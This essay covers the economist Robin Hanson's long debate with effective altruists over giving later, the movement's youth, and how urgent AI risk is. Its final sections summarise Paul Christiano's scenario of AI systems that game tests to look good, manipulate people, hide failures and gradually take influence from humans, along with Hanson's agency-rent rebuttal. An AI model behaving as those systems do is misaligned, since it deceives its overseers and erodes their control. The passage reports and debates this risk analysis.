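# Robin Hanson and effective altruism: giving later, AI risk and future generations

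## Hanson's place in and around the effective altruism movement

Robin Hanson is an American economist and associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia who writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He studied physics and the philosophy of science, then worked for nine years in Silicon Valley, at Lockheed and NASA, before starting his doctorate at Caltech at 34. Much of his academic work concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price can be read as a forecast. He is a long-standing, friendly critic among effective altruists. He shares their wish to help effectively and their concern for the very long-run future, but disputes several of their priorities. Three of those disputes have lasted: whether to donate now or invest the money and donate a larger sum much later, whether the dangers of advanced AI deserve so much of the movement's attention, and how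 far people today should try to determine the values of future generations.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, date it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The early work was mostly about global poverty. MacAskill had studied charities in the developing world and concluded that the best were hundreds of times more effective than the merely good ones. The movement grew quickly. Ord and MacAskill (2016) opened that year's main conference by saying it was the community's largest gathering yet, which had apparently been true of the conference every year.

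Effective altruism's priorities shifted as it grew. After the 2015 conference, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that a movement once mostly about poverty was becoming one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They took the criticism seriously, but said the movement had always been about challenging received wisdom.

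Much of the shift rests on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold far more people than the present, a longtermist will care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential. AI risk here means the existential risk from advanced AI that people can no longer control or correct.

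In one version of that worry, nicknamed "foom," a single AI system improves so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. Hanson doubts this will happen, and much of his doubt depends on what he calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. The smaller the jumps, the harder it is for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson still expects drastic change. In *The Age of Em*, he describes "ems", human minds copied into computers by scanning a brain and running a model with the same connections on fast hardware. He expects that cheap ems, perhaps within a century, would displace humans in most jobs, in an economy that might double in size every few weeks.

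### A shared blog and a shared audience

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about correcting for one's own biases. It had a few dozen authors, but most posts came from Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the foom scenario. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister blog, Less Wrong. The "rationalist" community that formed around it overlaps heavily with EA. In 2012 Hanson took on three co-bloggers, Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman, because he wanted time for a book. He made the blog personal again the following year. Wiblin went on to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and then at 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on their careers.

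Many people in and near EA had read Hanson for years before they argued with him in person. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else he had read. Alexander and Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, usually thought a claim of Hanson's impossible at first, then couldn't stop thinking about it.

### "A youth movement"

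Hanson spoke to effective altruists in Berkeley in 2013 about giving later, but his talk at EA Global in 2015 was better remembered. The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Hanson shared a session with the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. The programme, preserved in *EA Global Videos* (2015), also included a panel on superintelligence with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. In *Nature of altruism*, Hanson (2015) asked his listeners to consider whether altruism is anything more than social signalling. On his last slide, he described EA as a youth movement, and he wrote about the idea on his blog within days.

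Hanson began the post with a joke about an "effective cars" movement, whose young philosophers have discovered that cars should get people to the office and back. Hardly anyone objects to using evidence to do charity better, so he looked elsewhere for what might make EA distinctive, and settled on the youth of the people in the room. He thought their core position was close to the one young groups have usually held, that the old have run things badly and a new generation deserves to take over.

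He thought several details fit. Effective altruists preferred founding new organisations to changing old ones. Most knew little about the specifics of any charity field, yet proposed to re-evaluate all of them from scratch. They worried that their older selves would go back on the lifetime commitments they wanted to make now. They also trusted their own judgement about which reasoning counts as careful. One example was their concern about foom, which in his view was not based on formal statistics or any consensus theory.

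He did not mean this as an insult. In his view, young people bring passion, flexibility and a clean slate, while older people have experience and task-specific knowledge. Societies do get stuck, and it can take a whole cohort acting together to change them. The faults he saw were exaggeration, which he compared to the sixties counter-culture's belief that it had discovered sex, and a habit of shutting older people out. He was blunter in *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). By setting aside an existing hierarchy, he said, the young get to start at the top of a new one, and they then have reason to keep experienced people from joining. New jargon and a great deal of internal conversation help keep those people out.

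Hanson thought that youth movements achieve little at first, but that their members form strong bonds, learn skills, become more moderate and learn to compromise. Decades later, they hold positions of influence and know whom to call. He thought effective altruists could reasonably hope to mature into such a coalition. But he told Wiblin that, on this theory, honest members should not expect to do much good in the short run.

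The demographic part of Hanson's criticism has held up. Many people discussed the talk with him afterwards and none told him they disagreed with the label, and a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini still put the average age at 32.4. The charge of exaggeration is weaker. Hanson had contrasted MacAskill's suggestion that a few charities are vastly better than the rest with data from the economist Eva Vivalt, in which estimated effects followed something close to a bell curve. Within days he accepted a correction. Vivalt's data showed how hard it is to tell apart different ways of achieving the same effect, but did not address the differences between kinds of goals, which much of the EA claim is about.

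Wiblin agreed that the movement was young but disputed that it was exclusionary. He said many effective altruists see themselves as the next step in a long line of people who tried to measure what works, including those behind evidence-based policy. Hanson's timing also looks wrong. He expected a movement to have the most influence when its members reach their peak, around 40 or 50, but effective altruists were working in the leading AI companies well before most of them reached that age.

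### A grant for a rival scenario

Despite their disagreements, Hanson received funding from the movement. In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of EA causes, recommended a three-year grant to Hanson to study AI scenarios. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* lists the total as $277,435, including $12,910 added in 2017 to release him from teaching. Hanson proposed to work out the social consequences of human-level AI, assuming it would come from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no single actor in control.

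That scenario is close to the opposite of foom, and the funder did not think it was necessarily the most likely path. Its main reservation was that the scenario might prove to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. It funded the work anyway because it wanted more scenarios analysed, saw *The Age of Em* as a thoughtful model for such analysis, and believed that Hanson would otherwise work on something else.

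He returned to EA Global in August 2016 to give a talk on predicting the future of technology, and he also sat on EA Global's forecasting panel.

### Hidden motives

The 2018 interview was mainly about *The Elephant in the Brain*, which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler. The book grew out of a puzzle Hanson met after leaving physics for social science. He had moved because large improvements seemed easy to find there, but then noticed that hardly anyone ever adopts them. His explanation is that people often want something other than what they say they want. Humans enforce norms on one another, and many norms concern motives, so people benefit from having a presentable account of their own. On this view, the conscious mind is more like a press secretary than a president. The official motive is partly true, just as "the dog ate my homework" only works as an excuse because dogs sometimes do eat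 homework, but it explains less of people's behavior than they like to admit.

Charity is one of the book's ten cases, and Hanson judges donors by the standards of EA. Someone who mainly wanted to help would look up which charities work and give everything to the best one. A highly paid lawyer would earn money and hire others to help instead of serving soup in person. Most donors do none of this. Hanson infers that they are largely showing empathy, so that the people around them will see them as useful allies. A friend who helps whoever in the world needs it most is not much use to you, since you will almost never be that person.

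The first of Wiblin's two general objections was that the theory might explain anything. If people avoided doctors, he suggested, one could say they were signalling toughness. Hanson conceded that a simple theory without much structure can explain almost anything, but said the evidence is all in the details. For instance, employers reward the last year of college about three times as much as other years, although students learn no more in it.

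Wiblin also suggested that people may be mistaken about what helps. Many become doctors or teachers to improve the world, he said, and some change their plans when shown better options. Hanson replied that the ignorance itself looks suspicious. He cited a study of patients facing surgery that carried a few percent risk of death. Only 8% of them would pay $50 to learn the death rates of local surgeons and hospitals.

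Effective altruists are an awkward case for this theory because they do look up the data. Hanson said they should start by assuming they are like everyone else, especially in ways they would enjoy being different. To explain the remaining difference, he proposed that nerds lack the social skill to pretend one thing while doing another, so they find it safest to do sincerely what everybody else only professes. Wiblin was "not sure" this was much of an explanation, and it does seem to be the weakest part of the case. If the theory can explain both ignoring the evidence, as showing off, and following it, as a safe retreat from showing off, it is hard to see what effective altruists could do that would count against it. Hanson did not claim to know how much of their behaviour the theory explains, and he allowed that some people just care more.

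Hanson's practical advice holds either way. People give to impress others, so a donor's friends, as well as the donor, need to know that a charity works. This could backfire, since participants in laboratory games where players pay into a common pot punish those who give more than average as well as those who give less, apparently because they resent being shown up. Wiblin concluded more optimistically that a community that admires effectiveness lets its members show off in useful ways.

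Hanson also had a complaint that doesn't depend on motives. He said effective altruists have a taste for abstraction. They praised him for writing *The Age of Em* but rarely argued with its details. He wanted them to say what they had learned in the past five or ten years that nobody knew before.

### The Munich cancellation

In July 2020 a local group, EA Munich, invited Hanson to speak at its August meetup on reforming tort law, the law of compensation for harm. The organisers expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August they learned of criticism of some of his other writing, and after a debate they voted six to one, with one neutral, to cancel. EA Munich (2020) explained in *Why we decided to cancel the EA Munich meetup with Professor Robin Hanson* that many people had found his writing on rape and the "redistribution" of sex offensive and disturbing. The group often introduced newcomers to EA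 and feared that these people would associate such statements with the movement. Its members also doubted that they could moderate the discussion well, and some thought the statements could do harm even if Hanson meant them only as hypotheticals. The group had considered the worry that cancelling would feed "cancel culture". It admitted that it had communicated badly with Hanson, and it called his ideas interesting and valuable.

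The fullest defence of the group on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, came from a CEA employee writing in a personal capacity. *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident* argues that a small volunteer group has a good reason not to host a speaker most of its members don't want. CEA had told the organisers that either decision could be reasonable. The writer thought a *Slate* article critical of Hanson was uncharitable, but also that Hanson had hurt his best ideas by publishing some of his others.

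Others were more alarmed. One commenter feared that EA was taking its first steps towards a culture in which people dare not discuss important questions, and reported private messages from effective altruists who shared the fear but would not say so publicly. Another agreed that cancel culture was real and very harmful, but thought such pro-speech comments had only a 2–5% chance of becoming a serious liability for him. The affair was unrelated to Hanson's criticisms of EA, though it lost the movement some goodwill among people who valued having him around.

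In August 2022 Hanson reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* on the day it came out, and mentioned in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill had suggested the title of *The Age of Em*. He agreed with most of the book, including the claim that the future may be very big and that it is worth doing a lot to prevent extinction. His objections were to what MacAskill said about controlling how values change. Hanson also remarked that year that he was no longer part of the AI risk conversation.

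By September 2026 the Trump administration had made EA a target. Nolan and Forlini describe officials attacking it by name as part of their case against AI regulation. Many EA adherents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time, and 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Some people who had come to AI safety through EA no longer used the EA name and just said they worked on AI safety.

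## Whether to give now or invest and give later

Hanson advises most donors to wait. Investments usually grow, so if people will still need help later, a donor can help more of them by investing now and donating the larger sum years or generations afterwards. He has defended waits ranging from the rest of the donor's life to several centuries.

### The multiplier hole and Franklin's bequests

In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson imagines a hole in space that opens onto another Earth, whose people are much like us. Small objects can pass only from our side to theirs, and the hole makes a million copies of each, so one gold coin becomes a million. Hanson asks how tempted we would be to toss things in, and how small the multiplier could get before we stopped bothering. He then considers less attractive holes, such as one controlled by a government on the far side, one that works only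 one time in a thousand, or one we can't see through, where we have only good theoretical reasons to think anyone is there.

The hole stands for compound interest and the other Earth for the distant future. A donor can't see future people either, and the money may never reach them. At 2% a year after inflation, money also needs about 700 years to grow by a factor of a million.

Hanson's real-life example is Benjamin Franklin. In 1785 a French author mocked American optimism with a character called Fortunate Richard, who leaves money to be invested for 500 years before it goes to charity. Franklin responded by leaving £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, to be invested for 200 years. He died in 1790, and by 1990 the two funds held $2.3 million and $5 million. After inflation they had grown 35 and 76 times, or 1.8% and 2.2% a year. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*,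 puts the growth of the world economy slightly higher, at about 2.25% a year. But the funds' final size understates what they earned, because Franklin wanted the cities to spend part of the money on public works after the first century.

Hanson at first wondered why nobody had copied Franklin. Eighteen months later, in *Let Us Give To Future*, he reported that several people had, mostly without success. The London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797 with some £600,000 and left most of it to grow until every heir then living was dead. The courts took until 1859 to settle the case, legal fees consumed much of the fortune, and Parliament outlawed such wills. From 1936 the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts meant to last 500 or 1,000 years. An economist told a Pennsylvania court in 1977 that the trusts would end up owning the world. They survived, but they paid out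 every year and so stopped compounding. Anna Mott's smaller fund worked as intended, and her $1,000 became $215,000 for the city of Toledo in 2002.

Hanson concluded that many people want to give to the far future and that the law stops them, largely because lawmakers fear that old funds will take over the economy. He would let them give. He expected that the world would then save more, interest rates would fall, and investors would pay more attention to distant consequences, which policymakers often say they want. People would consume less at first and more later. He thought the fear of old funds was misplaced, since the donors are long dead and influence the world only through written and largely altruistic instructions.

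The economist Tyler Cowen objected that investment returns may fall below economic growth unless catastrophic risks are large. Hanson answered that returns have consistently exceeded growth. This is a weak defence of his own proposal, because he expects the funds to push interest rates down as they grow. A single trust like Franklin's can probably count on past returns, but not if many people set up such trusts. The trusts' history is also a problem, whatever the law ought to be, because legislators who allow a 500-year trust today cannot bind the legislators of 2300.

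Hanson later said that the example of Franklin had distracted people from his basic point, which only requires donors to wait until the end of their lives to give. Waiting longer might be even better, but it creates more tax problems and gives donors less control over how the money is spent.

### The Berkeley talk

Hanson made the lifetime version of the case in April 2013, at a UC Berkeley Faculty Club event he shared with Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities. Scott Alexander attended and described the event in *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013). Hanson listed many things donors could do to achieve more and argued, as he later would in *The Elephant in the Brain*, that people neglect them because they give mostly to look good. He told the audience that coming to such a talk probably didn't make them exceptions.

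Hanson considered investing before giving one of the steps donors neglect. He said that returns on investment had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. He argued that a gift made today grows with the economy that receives it, while an investment grows at the higher rate, so a donor should invest and then give just before death. He thought donors refuse because they want social credit for having given, and waiting would delay that credit for decades.

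Alexander had doubts about the mathematics but admitted that the charge applied to him. He recoiled from the idea of giving one lump sum at the end, because he felt he needed to be a good person before then. A commenter on his post was relieved by the idea, because he enjoyed building up savings and found it painful to spend them. Someone like that has a selfish reason to agree with Hanson, so I doubt we can judge from people's motives when the money does most good.

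### Whether a positive interest rate is enough

Hassenfeld and his GiveWell colleague Holden Karnofsky answered the comparison with growth by arguing that when a donor helps people who are sick or under-schooled, the later benefits grow faster than the economy. Hanson replied within days in *If More Now, Less Later*. He now thought he had been mistaken in the talk to ask for returns above growth, because if the need will be just as great in the future, any positive interest rate is enough to justify giving later.

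Hanson's argument starts from how people treat their own money. Spending today can also help a person later, for instance by paying for medicine or a new skill. Someone who saves must expect the savings to help her future self more than spending the money today would, because otherwise saving would leave her worse off both now and later. Hanson applies this to charity recipients. If a recipient saves anything, or could borrow more than she does, she must expect a later gift, enlarged by interest, to help her future self more than the same money given today. Donors therefore face a trade-off between helping recipients now and helping them later.

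As stated, this argument shows only that there is a tradeoff, not that waiting does more good. Suppose $100 given today provides $100 worth of help now and another $10 worth next year, because the recipient stays healthy and keeps working. Invested at 5%, the same money provides $105 worth of help next year. Waiting provides more help next year, as Hanson says, but giving now provides more in total. The argument can be repaired, because a patient person with the same needs in both years would spend the $100 in this example. If such a person saves it instead, the side benefits of spending must be smaller than the interest. But the repaired argument depends even more on recipients being able to save, and to earn about the same rate as the donor.

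Hanson exempted recipients who save nothing and borrow all they can. Many very poor people may fit that description. MacAskill cited studies that put the annual return at 7–48% for iron roofs and 30–39% for unconditional cash transfers. A family that could earn 30% a year from a better roof and still hasn't bought one is probably out of cash and unable to borrow more, in which case its choices don't show that it would prefer a later gift. Hanson granted that a donor might want to help such people now, or lend to them if the donor could overcome the usual barriers. But he thought waiting would do more good if others would be in the same position later.

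MacAskill has a better argument for that last claim. A 30% return to the poor easily beats the stock market, but it is a weaker reason to give at once than it seems, because the donor never gets the return to reinvest. The recipients use it for many different things, and the effects spread out until they grow no faster than the world economy. A gift made in ten years would set off a similar burst of benefits, so MacAskill counts these benefits as a fixed bonus that comes whether the donor gives now or later.

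I think this preserves much of Hanson's conclusion but brings back the condition he dropped. If the effects of today's gift keep growing with the economy, invested money has to grow faster than the economy to catch up. His original, stricter condition therefore seems safer.

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard argued against waiting on the grounds that recipients can invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today and they put it in an index fund returning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. Hanson's best answer is probably that the people who would benefit in a century are not the people who are poor today. Someone who is poor today has little reason to invest for strangers a century away, but a donor who cares equally about both groups does.

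### What changes while the money grows

At Berkeley, Hassenfeld had also argued that the world is running out of cheap ways to do good. In the 1960s childhood vaccination was the most cost-effective charity. Now 80% of children are vaccinated, and the rest are very hard to reach, often because they live in violent places. Something similar has happened with iodised salt, which prevents a common deficiency. Hanson accepted that this could be a good reason to give now, but he noted that people who expect global warming to turn the world into a hell can't use it, because they must also expect many people to need help.

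MacAskill's evidence mostly favours Hassenfeld. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to 1 billion between 1990 and 2011. Eradicating smallpox cost about $27 per life saved, whereas malaria bednets cost about $3,500. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, so the comparison exaggerates the trend, but interest could hardly make up for a change of that size, since even at 7% a year money grows only about 29-fold in fifty years.

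A patient donor can still gain when the average opportunity is getting worse, through what MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". Suppose the best charity available has a value of 1 per dollar, and each year brings a 10% chance of a new one worth 2. In years when none appears, the best existing option gets 20% worse. Over seven years the chance of at least one new opportunity is 52%, so a donor who holds out for one can expect a value of 1.04 per dollar, slightly more than the 1 from giving at once, before counting any interest.

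Paul Christiano, who organised the Berkeley event, favours waiting mainly to learn. Donors have rigorously assessed only a small fraction of the things they could fund, so in a few years they should know of better options than they do today. But most of that knowledge comes from people running and studying programmes, so he would fund the few activities that teach donors most and save much of the rest. Hanson thought a donor could leave even this learning until later in life, when experience makes it faster. That may work for one donor, but not if every donor does it. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism told the *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper that if everyone waits for somebody else to fund the research, they could be waiting a long time.

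Another reply, the haste consideration, is that recruiting donors compounds too. If I persuade one person to give as much as I do, I double my lifetime contribution, and that person can then recruit others. A group that doubled every two years would grow from one person to 17 billion in 68 years, so recruitment must run out long before then. But money spent on it early can beat the stock market for a while, and MacAskill treats fundraising charities as the main exception to his rule that donors can't reinvest the returns on their gifts. His own organization, Giving What We Can, gave $6 as its lowest estimate of what it raised for other charities per dollar received. I think Hanson could accept most of this, because it amounts to investing first in whatever raises the most money for good causes, and it stops applying once the easy recruits have joined.

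Donors also change, and someone who plans to give at 80 may prefer to keep the money by then. MacAskill recommends a donor-advised fund, where people give money irrevocably, get the tax deduction immediately, and choose the charities later. The fund doesn't guarantee that the older donor will choose well. MacAskill would trust his future self if reflection had changed his values, but not if he had come to earn more and conveniently decided that he owed others nothing.

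MacAskill suspects that investment returns may matter least, although they get the most attention because they are easy to measure. Thirty years at 7% multiplies a gift by about 7.5, but a donor who used to fund lifesaving programmes at the American government's rate of about $7 million a life, and then learns about bednets, can save 2,000 times as many lives with the same money.

The economist Philip Trammell has taken the case for waiting furthest, under the name of patient philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which becomes $17 million in 200 years. Trammell also explains why a donor might improve on the market's balance between present and future. Investors are impatient and demand extra interest for waiting. If they want 7%, and 2 points of that are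 due to impatience, the cost of doing a given amount of good is rising by only about 5% a year, and a patient donor gains the other 2 points. Taken literally, this would mean never giving. Trammell answers that the chance to invest on such terms eventually ends, perhaps because someone is about to seize the money or because the world is about to end.

### Alexander's calculation

Alexander tried to quantify the risk of the world ending. He imagined giving $10,000 to Ethiopia, either at once or fifty years later, when he expected to die. Invested at 7% a year, the money would grow to about $300,000. If he gave it at once, its benefits would grow with the Ethiopian economy, at 5% a year, to about $115,000. He rounded this up to $150,000 because more than one generation would enjoy the benefits. Waiting would therefore gain $150,000 if the world survived.

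If the world ends or stops needing charity first, the person who waited has given nothing, while the person who gave early has done some good. Alexander put that good at $15,000 if the end comes after ten years, $25,000 after twenty, $45,000 after thirty, $70,000 after forty and $150,000 just before fifty, an average of about $60,000. Waiting breaks even when the chance of doom times $60,000 equals the chance of survival times $150,000, which happens when the chance of doom is about 71%. So he should wait unless he was more than 70% sure the world would end before he died. He had hoped to prove the opposite, and he admitted that the analysis had so many problems that he didn't know where to start.

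By my own simpler calculation, using the 7% and 5% rates, waiting is better than giving now as long as it loses less than about 1.9% of its value a year (1 minus 1.05/1.07), whether from catastrophe, theft or vanishing opportunities. With Alexander's rounded figure of $150,000, the limit falls to 1.4% a year, which is the same as charity becoming half as effective over fifty years. He called that "a pretty high bar", but it looks much lower as an annual rate, and Hassenfeld's examples suggest that some kinds of charity have lost effectiveness much faster than that. The risk of extinction alone might not reach the limit, since the Stern Review on climate change assumed a risk of 0.1% a year.

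### Spending faster because of AI

By 2026 the largest funder in EA, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thought its money was losing value much faster than that. It had committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. One reason was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Another was that many new donors seemed likely to start giving, and organisations need time to grow before they can use that money well. The funder wrote that money today is worth more to these organisations than money in two years.

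Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes something like the haste consideration. A $250,000 grant in 2019 helped start a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first official cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Funders are likely to remember their successes, so this example is weak evidence about the average early grant. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave an example of the harm in waiting to learn. Her advisers identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but held back, partly to get more data, while children suffered irreversible harm.

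Some individual donors have sped up too. Julia Wise and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Kaufman reasoned that long-term savings would be mostly useless if AI went very badly and unnecessary if it went very well, so they would matter only if the world stayed fairly normal. He put the chance of things going very badly by 2028 at roughly 10%, though without much confidence. Spread over two years, that is about 5% a year, well above the 1.9% limit.

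MacAskill expected the same fast progress but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss saving most philanthropic money until AI begins to improve very rapidly. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could spend the proceeds on AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. They think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the case could fail altogether if large-scale giving requires slow practical experience that more AI labour can't speed up.

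Carol N (2026) of the funding platform Manifund replied that August in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might spend 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund preferred 30–50%, mainly because other future donors already hold AI shares. A billion dollars might be half of all philanthropic funding this year, but if it grows tenfold, so will everyone else's money, and the ten billion will make up a tiny share of the total.

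I find this a more serious objection than the risk of doom alone. If a fund grows tenfold, even a 50% chance of losing everything leaves it ahead on average, but growth doesn't help much if every other donor's fund has grown as well. The growth may also never come. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years, and noted how heavily AI safety's funders depend on those companies.

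Carol N traced part of the disagreement to what MacAskill wants the money to do. He thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction, and that how to do so may be clearer once the explosion has begun. Someone who mainly fears extinction has more reason to spend beforehand. Hanson acknowledged in his 2013 post that living in "an unusual time of great need or danger" would be a good reason to give now. For donors who accept the rest of his argument, the choice of when to give therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI makes this such a time.

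## Whether AI risk deserves so much attention now

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Hanson doubted that advanced AI made this an unusual time. He did not think people should ignore AI risk. He said AI would be a large part of the world when it arrived, and at some point it would be worth a fair amount of effort. He objected to the timing and, more strongly, to AI risk's share of what he called "altruistic mind space", the attention of people willing to think seriously about the future.

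Hanson was not worried about the number of AI risk researchers. Even when it is too early to work on a problem, he thought, somebody has to know enough to ask whether the time has come. A dozen people might be enough for AI risk, and he could see a case for a hundred if their work also advanced related subjects such as decision theory. He was bothered that tens or hundreds of thousands of other people who think about the future treat AI risk as the priority, though most of them can do little about it. He would have liked a book with twenty chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI risk. One of the interviewers, Robert Long, suggested measuring attention by what 80,000 Hours tells talented young people to do. Hanson said he would tell them to work out other scenarios and report what they found.

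Hanson's rule was to divide effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wanted to keep the kicker small at first, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is, or how much anyone can do about it, until people have explored it. Long raised the argument that AI might be the only known danger that could destroy everything of value. Hanson called that hyperbole, since anything that kills everybody destroys all the value that comes from us.

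### Reasons to wait

Two of Hanson's reasons for waiting would apply to almost any distant problem. People will know more later, and resources saved now will have grown, as he also argued in favor of giving later. He allowed for exceptions where early work would have an unusually large effect, but he wanted an argument that AI was such an exception.

He also thought that people learn to control things by watching particular systems go wrong. Engineers can deal with car crashes as they happen, because each crash is small and local. The designers of a nuclear plant analyse failures that never occur, but they work from a detailed design and can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks. To show how little anyone can do without such detail, Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police,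 which they could hardly have begun to do.

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) also describes what would keep AI in check. If AI develops as energy or transport did, many competing suppliers will sell similar systems that improve gradually and take over one task at a time. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might stop obeying its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes do too, and societies have ways of coping with coups. Other armies limit what any one army can do, and humans would have AI advisers of their own. Hanson would require owners to carry liability insurance for systems that might run out of control and hurt bystanders, as cars and planes can.

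Insurance looks like the weakest of these safeguards, because an insurer can't pay claimants who died in the catastrophe. The others work only if no single AI system becomes strong enough to ignore all the other systems, which is why so much of Hanson's case depends on whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

### Lumpiness and distance

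Hanson accepted that foom, if likely, would justify preparing early. If human-level AI is on average 200 years away but will arrive in a single unpredictable jump, each year carries a 1 in 200 chance, which is high enough to prepare for. If it comes through thousands of small advances instead, it might take 180 or 220 years, but the chance that it arrives next year is close to zero.

Hanson thought most innovation was gradual. The most cited papers collect only a small fraction of all citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every academic field, including mathematics. The best locomotives improved in many steps, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain. He recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was on trend after accounting for the computing power behind it, even though it looked like a leap.

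Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to make machine intelligence possible, while Hanson saw intelligence as a large collection of mostly specialised tools. Hanson pointed out that computers had long ago passed the estimated computing power of a cockroach but still could not do everything a cockroach does. He thought even the human takeover of the planet had needed only modest changes to a primate brain, enough for people to copy one another and accumulate culture. He said he would change his mind if someone showed him single innovations that brought very large gains. An architecture that made a system 10% better would matter little to the argument, but one that made it 100 times better would let one team leap ahead.

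Hanson estimated how far away human-level AI was by asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years. Their answers implied that it would take at least another century at the current pace, and perhaps several. Researchers asked directly when it would arrive tended to say in 40 or 50 years. He trusted those answers less, partly because the estimates roughly doubled when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. His advice to wait therefore depended on two separate premises, that progress would be smooth and that human-level AI was far away.

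By 2022, Hanson was puzzled that so many AI risk experts rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still thought work on AI risk was urgent. He asked why it is so valuable to work on controlling AI early if AI isn't unusually lumpy.

### Christiano's gradual loss of control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, offered an alternative to foom in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't so easily learn how to help Bob work out whether he should. In his scenario, as such systems take over more of the economy, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces create a sense of security by hiding their failures. People do get richer for a while,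 and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano describes a darker scenario in the second half of the post. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain it. Testing for good behaviour may then mostly reward systems for looking good. They could behave until some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, makes too many automated systems fail together for people to recover. Christiano also warns that a society that deals well with small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning, which is a direct problem for Hanson's advice to fix things as they break.

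Hanson answered with an economic argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). An agent is someone you pay to act for you, and agents can earn extra, called agency rents, because you can't see everything they know and do. He took Christiano to be predicting that smarter AIs would extract such enormous rents that people would end up worse off than if they had never used them. Hanson knew of no finding in economists' research on managing agents that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch is probably better off with capable ministers than with stupid ones.

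This argument depends heavily on the qualifier "other things being equal". Hanson himself lists hidden actions and easy coordination among agents as factors that make agency problems harder, and very capable AIs might well be better at hiding their actions and coordinating with each other.

Christiano replied that he had not predicted unusual rents, according to Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). He thought ordinary rents were enough, because they would gradually make AIs rich and influential as a group. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still lose their share of influence over the future, and might lose much more if the AIs turned to violence. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, given the original post's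 wording.

Carlier and Davidson also checked how much the economics could settle. Agency models measure what an agent earns from a job but don't cover what it does with the money. In nearly all of them, the employer knows every action open to the agent, which rules out a catastrophic surprise by assumption. After asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. In Hanson's favour, they noted that AIs are easy to copy and that competition between the copies could keep rents down. But the large literature he appealed to contains little evidence for or against either his conclusion or Christiano's.

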